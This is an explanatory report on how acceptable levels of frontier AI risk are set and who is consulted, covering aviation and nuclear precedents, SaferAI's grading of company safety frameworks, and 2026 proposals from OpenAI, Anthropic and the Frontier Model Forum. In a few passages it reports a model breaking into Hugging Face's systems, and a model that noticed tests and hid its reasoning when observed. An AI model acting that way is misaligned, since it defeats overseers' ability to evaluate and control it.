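# Consulting the public and regulators on acceptable levels of AI risk

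## What an acceptable level of AI risk is and who can be asked about it

An acceptable level of AI risk is the most risk that someone with authority to decide will allow an AI system to impose, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from those models. In these frameworks, companies promise to add safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a set threshold. Governments have also begun to write thresholds into rules. Whoever sets a threshold decides how much risk other people will live with, and company staff, outside experts, regulators and ordinary citizens could all have a say in that decision.

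Civil aviation settled decades ago what level of risk is acceptable, and writers on AI risk often refer to its standard. American regulations require that any failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airliner, be "extremely improbable". The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines this in its guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The guidance is voluntary, so manufacturers may propose another way of proving that a design is safe enough, but they cannot choose the standard it must meet.

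The number has a homely origin. British regulators worked it out in the 1960s for Concorde. They took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours, put roughly a tenth of those down to faults in aircraft systems, and so wanted system faults to cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking every hazard against that total was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred separate ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

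10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

One in a billion is therefore the allowance for each type of failure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equal to one in 114,155 years of flying. But by the British calculation, the allowance for all system failures together is a hundred times higher, about one in 1,142 years. The FAA adds that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a low calculated probability does not excuse a design if experience suggests the failure can happen. The standard also rests on a judgement that the accident rate of the 1960s was a reasonable starting point for deciding how much risk passengers should tolerate.

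An AI company might commit to adding safeguards once a model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Uplift means help beyond what that person could get without the model. This threshold doesn't specify a probability, a number of deaths or a period of time. The company chooses the wording and, unless a law provides otherwise, decides when a model has met the threshold.

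### The terms

Safety standards define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the same definition and considers benefits only later, as a reason to accept more or less risk. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards, and most mature industries compare it with a fixed limit.

AI companies increasingly use a different measure, marginal risk, which is how much a model changes the risk relative to some baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), one company compares its model with human performance, while another uses its own previous model or a competitor's. If five successive releases each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, they add five points in total, even though each may look harmless compared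 with its predecessor.

A risk threshold is a limit stated in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Campos and colleagues, like many writers, call the acceptable level of risk a "risk tolerance". They give the example of allowing no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Such a limit also needs a scope, such as which hazards it covers. American rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), until the regulator replaced the three with a single limit of 100 in a million. The new limit is about as strict as the old ones combined, since they added up to 90 in a million.

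A capability threshold is a limit stated in terms of what a model can do. Companies usually require certain safeguards once a model reaches it, and a developer may pass the threshold if those safeguards are in place. A red line is a capability or behaviour that the rule-maker treats as unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

### The judgement inside a capability threshold

A company that sets a capability threshold has also set an acceptable risk level, whether or not anyone there calculated it. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty groups a year try to make a biological weapon, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a success would kill 10,000 people. The company counts uplift as meaningful only if it at least doubles a group's chances. It can then release, without extra safeguards, a model that almost doubles them. If all the groups use the model, the yearly chance of a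 successful attack rises from about 0.5% to nearly 1%, adding almost fifty expected deaths a year. If only five groups are trying, the same threshold permits about five additional expected deaths a year.

Campos and colleagues describe how three things depend on one another: the level of risk, the capability at which a developer must act, and the strength of the safeguards it must then have. Any two determine the third. Developers currently set the capabilities and safeguards, so the level of risk is a result of those choices, and most outsiders have no way to work it out.

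Koessler and colleagues would reverse the order. A company or regulator would first state how much risk is too much. Analysts would then map the routes by which a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would pass that limit. They still want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds from day to day, because estimates of AI risk are so poor. There are few past incidents to count, nobody understands well why models fail, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A company under pressure to release could also exploit that uncertainty to produce a low estimate.

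These are good reasons not to let a single uncertain estimate decide a release, but weaker reasons for leaving the acceptable level of risk unstated. A company that has not set a level in advance can judge any later estimate tolerable. Koessler and colleagues hope a stated limit would prevent this sort of motivated reasoning. As of April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still mostly used capability thresholds instead of limits on risk, often with no safety margin for errors in testing.

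### Why expected deaths do not settle it

The expected number of deaths cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose one activity is certain to kill one person every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Both have an expected toll of one death a year, yet a person could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second. A thousand deaths at once can empty a town or overwhelm its hospitals, and there may be no chance to learn from a small accident before the large one. Someone else could answer that each death matters equally however many others happen that day, and that a society that spends extra to avoid large accidents will save fewer lives for its money.

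Some regulators have taken a side. The Dutch nuclear limit, as Koessler and colleagues report it, is a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people. Dividing by N² instead of N makes the limit tighten faster than the death toll grows:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly probability allowed | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
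| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

If only expected deaths mattered, the last column would not change. Instead the allowance shrinks tenfold each time the accident gets ten times bigger.

Regulators who agree that large accidents deserve special treatment still disagree about how strict to be. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the British Health and Safety Commission treated a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable in the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office set the equivalent limit for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Both figures come from a 2020 survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. The 1 in 1,000 chance in the example above would exceed both limits.

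Who the victims are can matter too. American oil and gas facilities have to meet tighter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. This rule makes sense on grounds of fairness or vulnerability, but it couldn't be derived from the total number of expected deaths alone.

### Two lines and the space between them

Many regulators set two risk thresholds instead of one. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce, while risk below the lower one is broadly acceptable and nobody has to reduce it further. British nuclear regulators, for instance, set the thresholds for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of death a year. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth.

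The word "grossly" makes ALARP stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. If a safeguard costs £3 million and prevents harm that an analyst values at £2 million, an ordinary comparison would reject it. Under ALARP the operator probably has to install it, because £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million. If the safeguard cost £50 million, the operator could probably decline. ALARP puts the burden on whoever creates the risk and maintains pressure to improve after the worst dangers have gone. Critics call it vague, and some say it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

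To apply the scheme to frontier AI, somebody would have to set both lines, decide how disproportionate a cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate, and decide which costs to include. A delayed release costs the company revenue and may deprive patients of a useful medical tool, and these two losses may not deserve equal weight.

### Ways of fixing the level

Koessler and colleagues find that regulators have set acceptable risk levels in three main ways: looking at the risks people already accept in daily life, copying limits from other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. They treat a fourth, expert opinion, mainly as a way to estimate how likely a harm is and as one consideration in setting capability thresholds.

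Before the risks people accept in daily life can be used to set a numerical level for AI risk, someone has to decide whether involuntary risks should meet a stricter standard, and how much stricter. The comparison is appealing because it uses what people do instead of what they tell a pollster. For example, the fact that millions drive to work is taken as a sign that they find the risk tolerable. But drivers benefit from the journey and have some control over the danger, while someone who dies in an epidemic that a criminal started with a model's help had neither, and may never have used the model.

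Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, which may be why so many have the same limit for an individual, a one in a million chance of death per year. Regulators who do this still have to judge what to copy. American nuclear regulators looked at coal, the rival way of making electricity, but AI has no obvious rival of that kind. When the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and Britain's AI Security Institute brought experts together at the AI Action Summit, some participants doubted that nuclear or aviation limits could carry over to a technology so new and so general. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. That partly answers the objection about novelty, but it is a weaker answer to the one about generality,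 since a reactor has a single purpose.

Cost-benefit analysis is the most systematic of the methods and the least used. Maritime regulators used it to set a standard for ships. They calculated how much benefit aviation delivers for each life it puts at risk, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues think AI may still need this approach because its benefits may resemble no other industry's, but they warn that revenue may greatly understate the value of a scientific advance to society. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis ill-suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to measure. In any version, the analyst must put a value on a human life, decide how much future generations count, and decide whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one.

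Experts can narrow the range of plausible probabilities and point out when a proposed limit is impossible to check. For example, a virologist might estimate the chance of an epidemic at 1%, which the public could not do for itself. But the virologist has no more authority to decide whether 1% is too high than the people who would fall ill.

### Four different questions

Someone who consults people about AI risk may be asking any of four questions. One is how dangerous a system is. Campos and colleagues, for example, suggest surveying specialists in successive rounds to learn which hacking task a model would have to master to make a criminal gang ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. The answer is a forecast, so specialists are the right people to ask.

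Whether ten points would be too many is a question about acceptable risk. Answering it means judging what the gang's victims should have to bear and for what benefit, so there is a case for asking them.

How much risk is acceptable is also a separate question from how a model should behave, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in politics or go along with a user who is plainly wrong. Ziosi and colleagues describe research on whose values a model should follow and how designers might balance competing views. A company could consult widely on those topics without learning what chance of a catastrophe people would tolerate.

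Regulators can also ask whether a draft rule is workable. When the FAA proposed changes to its airliner safety rules in December 2022, almost every organisation that commented asked for a closer match with the European rules, because two sets of requirements would burden manufacturers. In response, the FAA moved its text closer to the European rules, as its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains. The consultation did not change the one-in-a-billion figure, which had stood since Concorde.

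*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, has a separate criterion for asking about acceptable risk. One developer scores 0% on it because the graders found no evidence that it had asked the public what levels of risk they find acceptable or sought regulators' views on this. Regulator input on acceptable risk means advice or instruction from a public authority about the level itself. It differs from a government institute's testing of a model before release, which helps to establish how dangerous the model is.

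The first two questions overlap slightly. A forecaster who thinks the chance of disaster is between 1% and 5% has to choose what to report, and the choice depends partly on whether overestimating or underestimating seems worse. According to the OECD, participants at the summit discussion said that a precise probability can hide how much of a threshold is a value judgement.

### Informing, consulting and sharing the decision

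Even the right question is of little use if the answer can't affect the decision. A company that publishes its safety framework informs the public of what it has already decided. Consulting means asking for people's views before making the decision oneself. A public consultation invites anyone to respond, while a citizens' panel brings together a small group, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence, deliberate and report. In both cases the organiser is free to change nothing in response.

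Sharing the decision gives the people asked some power over the result, unlike only informing them. One proposal from Koessler and colleagues includes versions of both. If a company's risk estimate passed a set limit, the company might have to notify its regulator, which alone would only be informing. The company would share the decision if the regulator could also veto it or had to give permission before the company went ahead.

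Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both think regulators should ideally set the acceptable level of risk. The argument is about incentives as much as legitimacy, because a frontier AI company collects the revenue from a release while much of the possible harm would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Campos et al. add that regulators should act through democratically legitimate processes, and that until they do, developers should consult the public and seek whatever guidance regulators can give. A regulator setting the level would need enough expertise to check companies' risk estimates, and perhaps to produce its own.

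Anyone consulting the public on AI risk would also have to decide which public to ask. A power station's neighbours live in a small area, and a regulator can hold a meeting there. A frontier model is sold in most of the world, and an attack it made possible could happen in a country where the developer has no office and the developer's regulator has no authority.

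## Whom AI companies consulted when they set their own thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks that say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. According to AGORA's copy of the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company should define this threshold "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate".

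That wording gives companies a lot of discretion. The text does not define a trusted actor, so each company can choose its own. It defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so an American developer could keep the promise without consulting any other government. The phrase "as appropriate" also lets the developer decide whether to consult its own. The input does not have to be about acceptable risk either, because companies may define their thresholds by what a model can do. For example, a company could ask a biologist which laboratory task makes a good test without asking anyone how much risk is too much.

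Under a separate commitment, voluntary like the others, the companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing their models and judging whether their frameworks are adequate. A company can therefore comply by stating that it involved nobody, but not by keeping silent. The companies also promised to explain how they had decided on their thresholds, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, a promise the UK government stressed when it announced the agreement.

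### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks that signatories had published. It listed six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised a framework but not produced one.

Researchers scored the companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: how a company finds risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the decisions. A framework that does not mention a subject scores 0% on that criterion. A bare acknowledgement gets 10%, partial treatment 25%, and so on up to 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups, a second scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all 780 scores. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to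 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

One criterion requires a company to have a structured way of seeking the public's views on its acceptable risk level, and to set conditions under which it must get regulators' input on that level. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it lists "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums" among the things that inform its capability thresholds.

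Even the 10% looks generous, because reading research doesn't involve consulting anyone and an industry forum consists of developers talking to one another. All twelve companies scored 0% on a neighbouring criterion, which requires them to justify accepting more risk than industries such as aviation or nuclear power do.

These low marks barely affect the totals. The criterion's share of the overall score is

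25% × 35% × 20% × 50% = 0.875%

In SaferAI's ranking, a company that ran an exemplary national consultation would gain less than one point out of a hundred. Consultation makes up half of the score for the process of setting an acceptable level of risk. That process is one part of the score for setting the level, which is itself one part of the score for risk analysis. A company can gain seven points, eight times as much, by stating an acceptable level clearly, with a probability and a severity, no matter who chose the level. SaferAI chose the weights according to what it thinks matters for managing risk, so the ranking is of little use to readers who care more about who has the right to choose the level.

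The criterion comes from Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the grading, so SaferAI is grading companies against its own advice. Campos and colleagues define an acceptable risk level as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Under this definition, the level depends on what other people will accept, so a company cannot find it by studying its models or consulting its own conscience. This is why they want developers to ask other people until regulators take over the decision.

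The recommendation to consult is a single sentence that doesn't specify a method, which public a company should ask, what the question should be, or what the company owes the people who answer. That may excuse some of the zeros, but it hardly explains why eleven of the twelve companies wrote nothing on the subject after promising in Seoul to say how outsiders were involved.

SaferAI read only the companies' frameworks, so a company that consulted officials in private, or described a consultation in another document, would still score 0%. Scores can also be too high, because a company may not do what its framework says. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the customary document reporting them. And a company could earn full marks for a consultation with leading questions, since the criteria cover whether a process exists and not how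 good it is.

SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its own that summer. The scores of zero are therefore good evidence about the 2025 frameworks but weak evidence about their successors.

SaferAI, which recommends public consultation, discloses that it contributed to the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third in the ranking with 24%. That framework still scored 0% on consultation, as most of the others did. G42 presumably had the last word on the text, but the result suggests that consultation was not a high priority for anyone involved.

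### What companies do ask outsiders

Companies bring in outsiders for other purposes. The table compares the consultation score with three other scores from the same study for five of the best-known developers and G42.

| Developer | Outsiders check its risk models | External auditors | Shares information with peers and governments | Asks the public or regulators about acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
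| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 90% | 0% |
| G42 | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Anthropic and G42 scored close to the maximum for sharing information with governments and other companies, but zero for asking what level of risk is acceptable. When a company sends a government a report on a dangerous model, it informs the government without asking it for a decision.

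Anthropic said that it would seek outside input while developing and carrying out its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. An expert may well tell the company that a test is too easy or that a safeguard can be bypassed, and using that advice would improve its estimate of the risk. But Anthropic did not invite experts to discuss how much risk it would accept.

OpenAI credits outsiders in general terms. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a revision of its safety framework, the company said the changes drew on its own testing, "insights from external experts" and lessons from the field. One change was to stop treating persuasion as a risk under the framework and handle it through other policies. Experts can estimate how persuasive a model is, but whether mass persuasion should count as a severe harm depends partly on what people want protection from. The announcement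 doesn't identify whose views OpenAI considered on that question.

Government testing is the easiest of these activities to mistake for regulator input, because a public authority takes part. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two capability thresholds in its framework, for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate those capabilities before it deployed the model. Their findings could show whether Astra had reached the threshold, but OpenAI had set that threshold and did not ask them to change it.

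*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, which makes its good behaviour in the test hard to interpret. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. The company may have had sound reasons, but it had to decide how much uncertainty the rest of the world should live with, and the testers' job ended before that decision.

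The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, under the 2025 revision, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management decides. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these judgements. Directors can overrule managers, which is a real check, but they are still part of the organisation that wants to release the model.

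The thresholds that companies have chosen vary a great deal. SaferAI quotes xAI's threshold for misuse as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's dollar figure is more than a hundred times xAI's, but the comparison is rough because the two serve different purposes. OpenAI uses its definition to decide which dangers its framework covers at all. Neither company attaches a probability to its figures. Even so, people outside the companies could have a reasonable opinion on whether an attack that kills 500 people is severe enough to count, without knowing how a language model works.

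### When a rival drops its safeguards

Some companies have reserved the right to relax their requirements if a competitor takes fewer precautions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 had a similar clause. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small. Meta's threshold may have a similar effect. It applies to models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matches what is already available may not meet it.

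The argument for such clauses is sensible. A criminal who can already use one unprotected model gains little from a second. A company that keeps its safeguards in that situation makes the world hardly any safer, while annoying some customers and losing others, perhaps to the competitor that has none.

This reasoning causes trouble when two companies apply it to each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% while companies A and B both keep their safeguards. If B drops its safeguards, the chance rises to 4%. If A then does the same, criminals have two unprotected models to try, and the chance rises to 4.5%. A can truthfully say that it added only a small risk. But if B later considers restoring its safeguards while A's model is still unprotected, B can truthfully say that this would reduce the risk only slightly, from 4.5% to 4%. Restoring both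 companies' safeguards would bring the risk back to 1%, but neither company has a reason to go first.

OpenAI's proviso would forbid A's move in this example because the overall risk goes up, while Anthropic's wording would allow it. The proviso is worth having, but OpenAI itself would estimate whether the overall risk had risen, and a change of half a point would be very hard to detect.

SaferAI objects that these clauses tie a company's standard to what the industry does rather than to a fixed level of risk. They also fit badly with the Seoul promise to hold a model back when its risks exceed the threshold, since a company can keep that promise by lowering its requirements. Ordinary people might support such a clause because they would prefer that the more careful company stay in business. If so, it would be useful to know how far they would let that company lower its requirements.

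### Thresholds that change as models reach them

xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework followed in August, and the thresholds were gone. SaferAI records the sequence without showing that one event caused another, and the draft thresholds may simply have been bad ones. But nobody outside xAI had to agree to the change, and an outsider has no way of telling a correction from a retreat.

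OpenAI faced the same difficulty on a larger scale a year later. In July 2026 one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said that it was rewriting its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the document, much of which dated from 2023. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists the changes the company described, all of them safeguards: more monitoring during development, earlier work on alignment and security, tougher protections when it scales up the later stages of training, and more computing power for studying how its systems reason. The article doesn't mention any invitation to the public or regulators to comment on the new thresholds, although a short news report could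 easily leave that out.

By November OpenAI was describing some of the results, including a new requirement for a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to outside customers. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. How demanding a safety case is depends on the definition of "safe enough", so the stricter procedure makes it more important to know who defined it.

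### A question for society

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and measure progress by perplexity, a statistic for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Developers would commit not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

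*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reproduces OpenAI figures that Pachocki published, expressed as logarithms of perplexity on one of the company's datasets. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company saw what Pachocki called transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and it expects more somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70. He also listed the measure's weaknesses: developers test on different data, the score does not translate directly into the tasks a model can do, and longer reasoning makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

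A citizens' panel could say what chance of a disastrous cyberattack its members would tolerate in return for faster progress in medicine, but it could not sensibly choose between 0.70 and 0.68. Specialists could then try to work out which value respects the panel's answer. Pachocki's proposal starts with the specialists' task of choosing a value. The Vanguard USA found no other developer described as agreeing to the proposal, so in late November the limits were one company's suggestion.

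About a week later, OpenAI published a broader statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. The company proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and said developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It described how far AI should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer".

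The statement includes no procedure for consulting society. It mentions no vote, panel, agency, parliament or date. Its closest thing to a plan is a call for AI developers to work together on common standards. OpenAI has also answered part of the question itself by calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, which is a serious thing for such a company to put in writing, but it doesn't say who would decide when that choice had to be made.

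Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals on 30 November as the second part of an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that would let regulators block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop a company whose models passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set those thresholds, and Amodei suggested no values.

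The essay's answer to who should decide is close to what Campos and colleagues recommend. Diario TI's summary of the five principles does not cover how the agency should find out what risk people accept. That may matter less than it seems, because American agencies ordinarily invite comments on draft rules, as the FAA did for airliners, and a law that put an agency in charge of thresholds might lead to a public consultation. According to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Amodei also wrote that society deserves to see the company's thinking, its actions and its policy advice. Letting people see a company's reasoning is a good start, but it informs them without asking what risk they accept.

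Some elected politicians reject the premise that the question is how fast to develop AI. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban it. A consultation that offered people only a choice of speeds would leave out the ban these two politicians prefer.

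### A number in a draft law

Anthropic has also proposed a threshold to Congress. In October 2026 it was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, drawing on a report in Politico, says the wording mirrors California laws. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block the model.

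Anthropic's draft bill is unlike anything in the frameworks, because the lawmakers who receive its number have the authority to change it. It's still not a public consultation. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. A company that sends a draft to lawmakers is lobbying them, and it chooses where the discussion starts.

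Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argues that the threshold is far too high because the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people. This is slightly overstated, since the developer would still have to test the model, report on it publicly and submit to outside evaluation. But the government could not block the model, and fraud would never meet the threshold, however much money it cost. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

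The argument over the bill's figure of 50 deaths has drawn attention away from the probability of harm, which the threshold doesn't specify. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within the year. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the bill's figure. A judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance is "foreseeable" and "imminent", so courts would set the acceptable probability one model at a time.

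The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei argued a month later that federal law should set only a minimum and leave states free to be stricter. The two positions are hard to reconcile. If federal law is a minimum, the voters of a single state can insist on less risk than Congress allows.

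### The case for letting companies decide

In the first part of his essay, in September, Amodei argued that companies should set standards together while lawmakers catch up, because AI is advancing quickly and laws take time to pass (the passage appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). This is a convincing reason to act before there is a law, but a poor reason not to consult anyone in the meantime. OpenAI could have consulted many people in the two years and eight months between first publishing its framework in December 2023 and announcing the rewrite in August 2026.

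Companies also know their models better than anyone else. Until Pachocki published his figures, outsiders could not have known where on OpenAI's scale the new abilities had appeared. This knowledge helps companies estimate the danger, but it does not help them decide how much of it other people should accept.

Competition is a more serious objection to leaving consultation to individual companies. A company that consulted the public, got a strict answer and obeyed it might lose customers to one that had never asked. OpenAI says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards. The same pressure affects companies that choose their own level of acceptable risk, so competition does not justify letting them do so. According to Diario TI, Amodei thinks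 self-regulation is not enough, because one company that breaks ranks could endanger the public. He also wrote in September that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

AI companies have sometimes shown restraint without being forced to. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. The companies' internal thresholds and reviews evidently do sometimes lead them to pause. But these pauses don't show whether the public would have set the same limits. The public might prefer looser or stricter ones.

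Anthropic's plans allow an unusually direct comparison between what a company recommends for everyone and what it does on its own. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends. Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, and it would be odd to blame a company for doing more than the law requires. Before its shares went on sale in November, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

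A consultation run by an AI company may not be worth much, because the company would write the question, choose whom to ask and remain free to ignore the answers, and it could then advertise the exercise as public consent. This is a good reason for a regulator to run the consultation instead, as Campos and colleagues would prefer. It is a weaker reason to keep the present arrangement, in which the company has the same interest in the outcome and holds no such consultation. If a company published its question and the answers before it decided, other people could at least see when it had gone against those answers.

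## The Frontier Model Forum and outside researchers as sources of thresholds

AI companies also work on thresholds together through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that several of them founded in 2023. The Forum's *Our mission* says that member firms fund it through fees and that their representatives sit on the board that oversees its director, Chris Meserole. The Forum tries to identify good practice, advance safety research, and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It has the legal form of an American trade association but says it doesn't lobby.

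In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Membership* requires an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models carry risks, and to show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale, which a patients' group could not do.

Outsiders can still contribute. In *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum says it seeks out organisations with experience of safety frameworks, along with researchers and policymakers who work on AI safety and security. That description could include regulators but not ordinary citizens. In its founding announcement, *Our purpose*, the Forum promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The board was to help guide strategy while the companies led the work.

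Most of the Frontier Model Forum's early papers dealt with testing. It turned to thresholds in February 2025 with the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). In May, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological risks, after discussions among the Forum's members and biosafety specialists. These specialists can judge which laboratory skills most would-be attackers lack, and therefore what kind of help from a model would matter.

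### How a threat scenario becomes a threshold

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, explains how the Forum's members set their thresholds. Companies first choose which risks to cover. The Forum recommends safety frameworks for risks with four features: the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to that harm, and it could happen very suddenly or be impossible to undo. Members broadly agree on three such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against people's intentions or rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework covers at least two of the three.

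Because of the condition about speed and irreversibility, a company could leave out discrimination in lending or the loss of millions of jobs, which would usually build up over years, however many people they harmed. The Forum says many developers have other policies for other risks. It also argues that its chosen dangers suit a technical approach because governments generally recognise them, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. But governments that agree a biological attack would be terrible may still disagree about how small its probability has to be.

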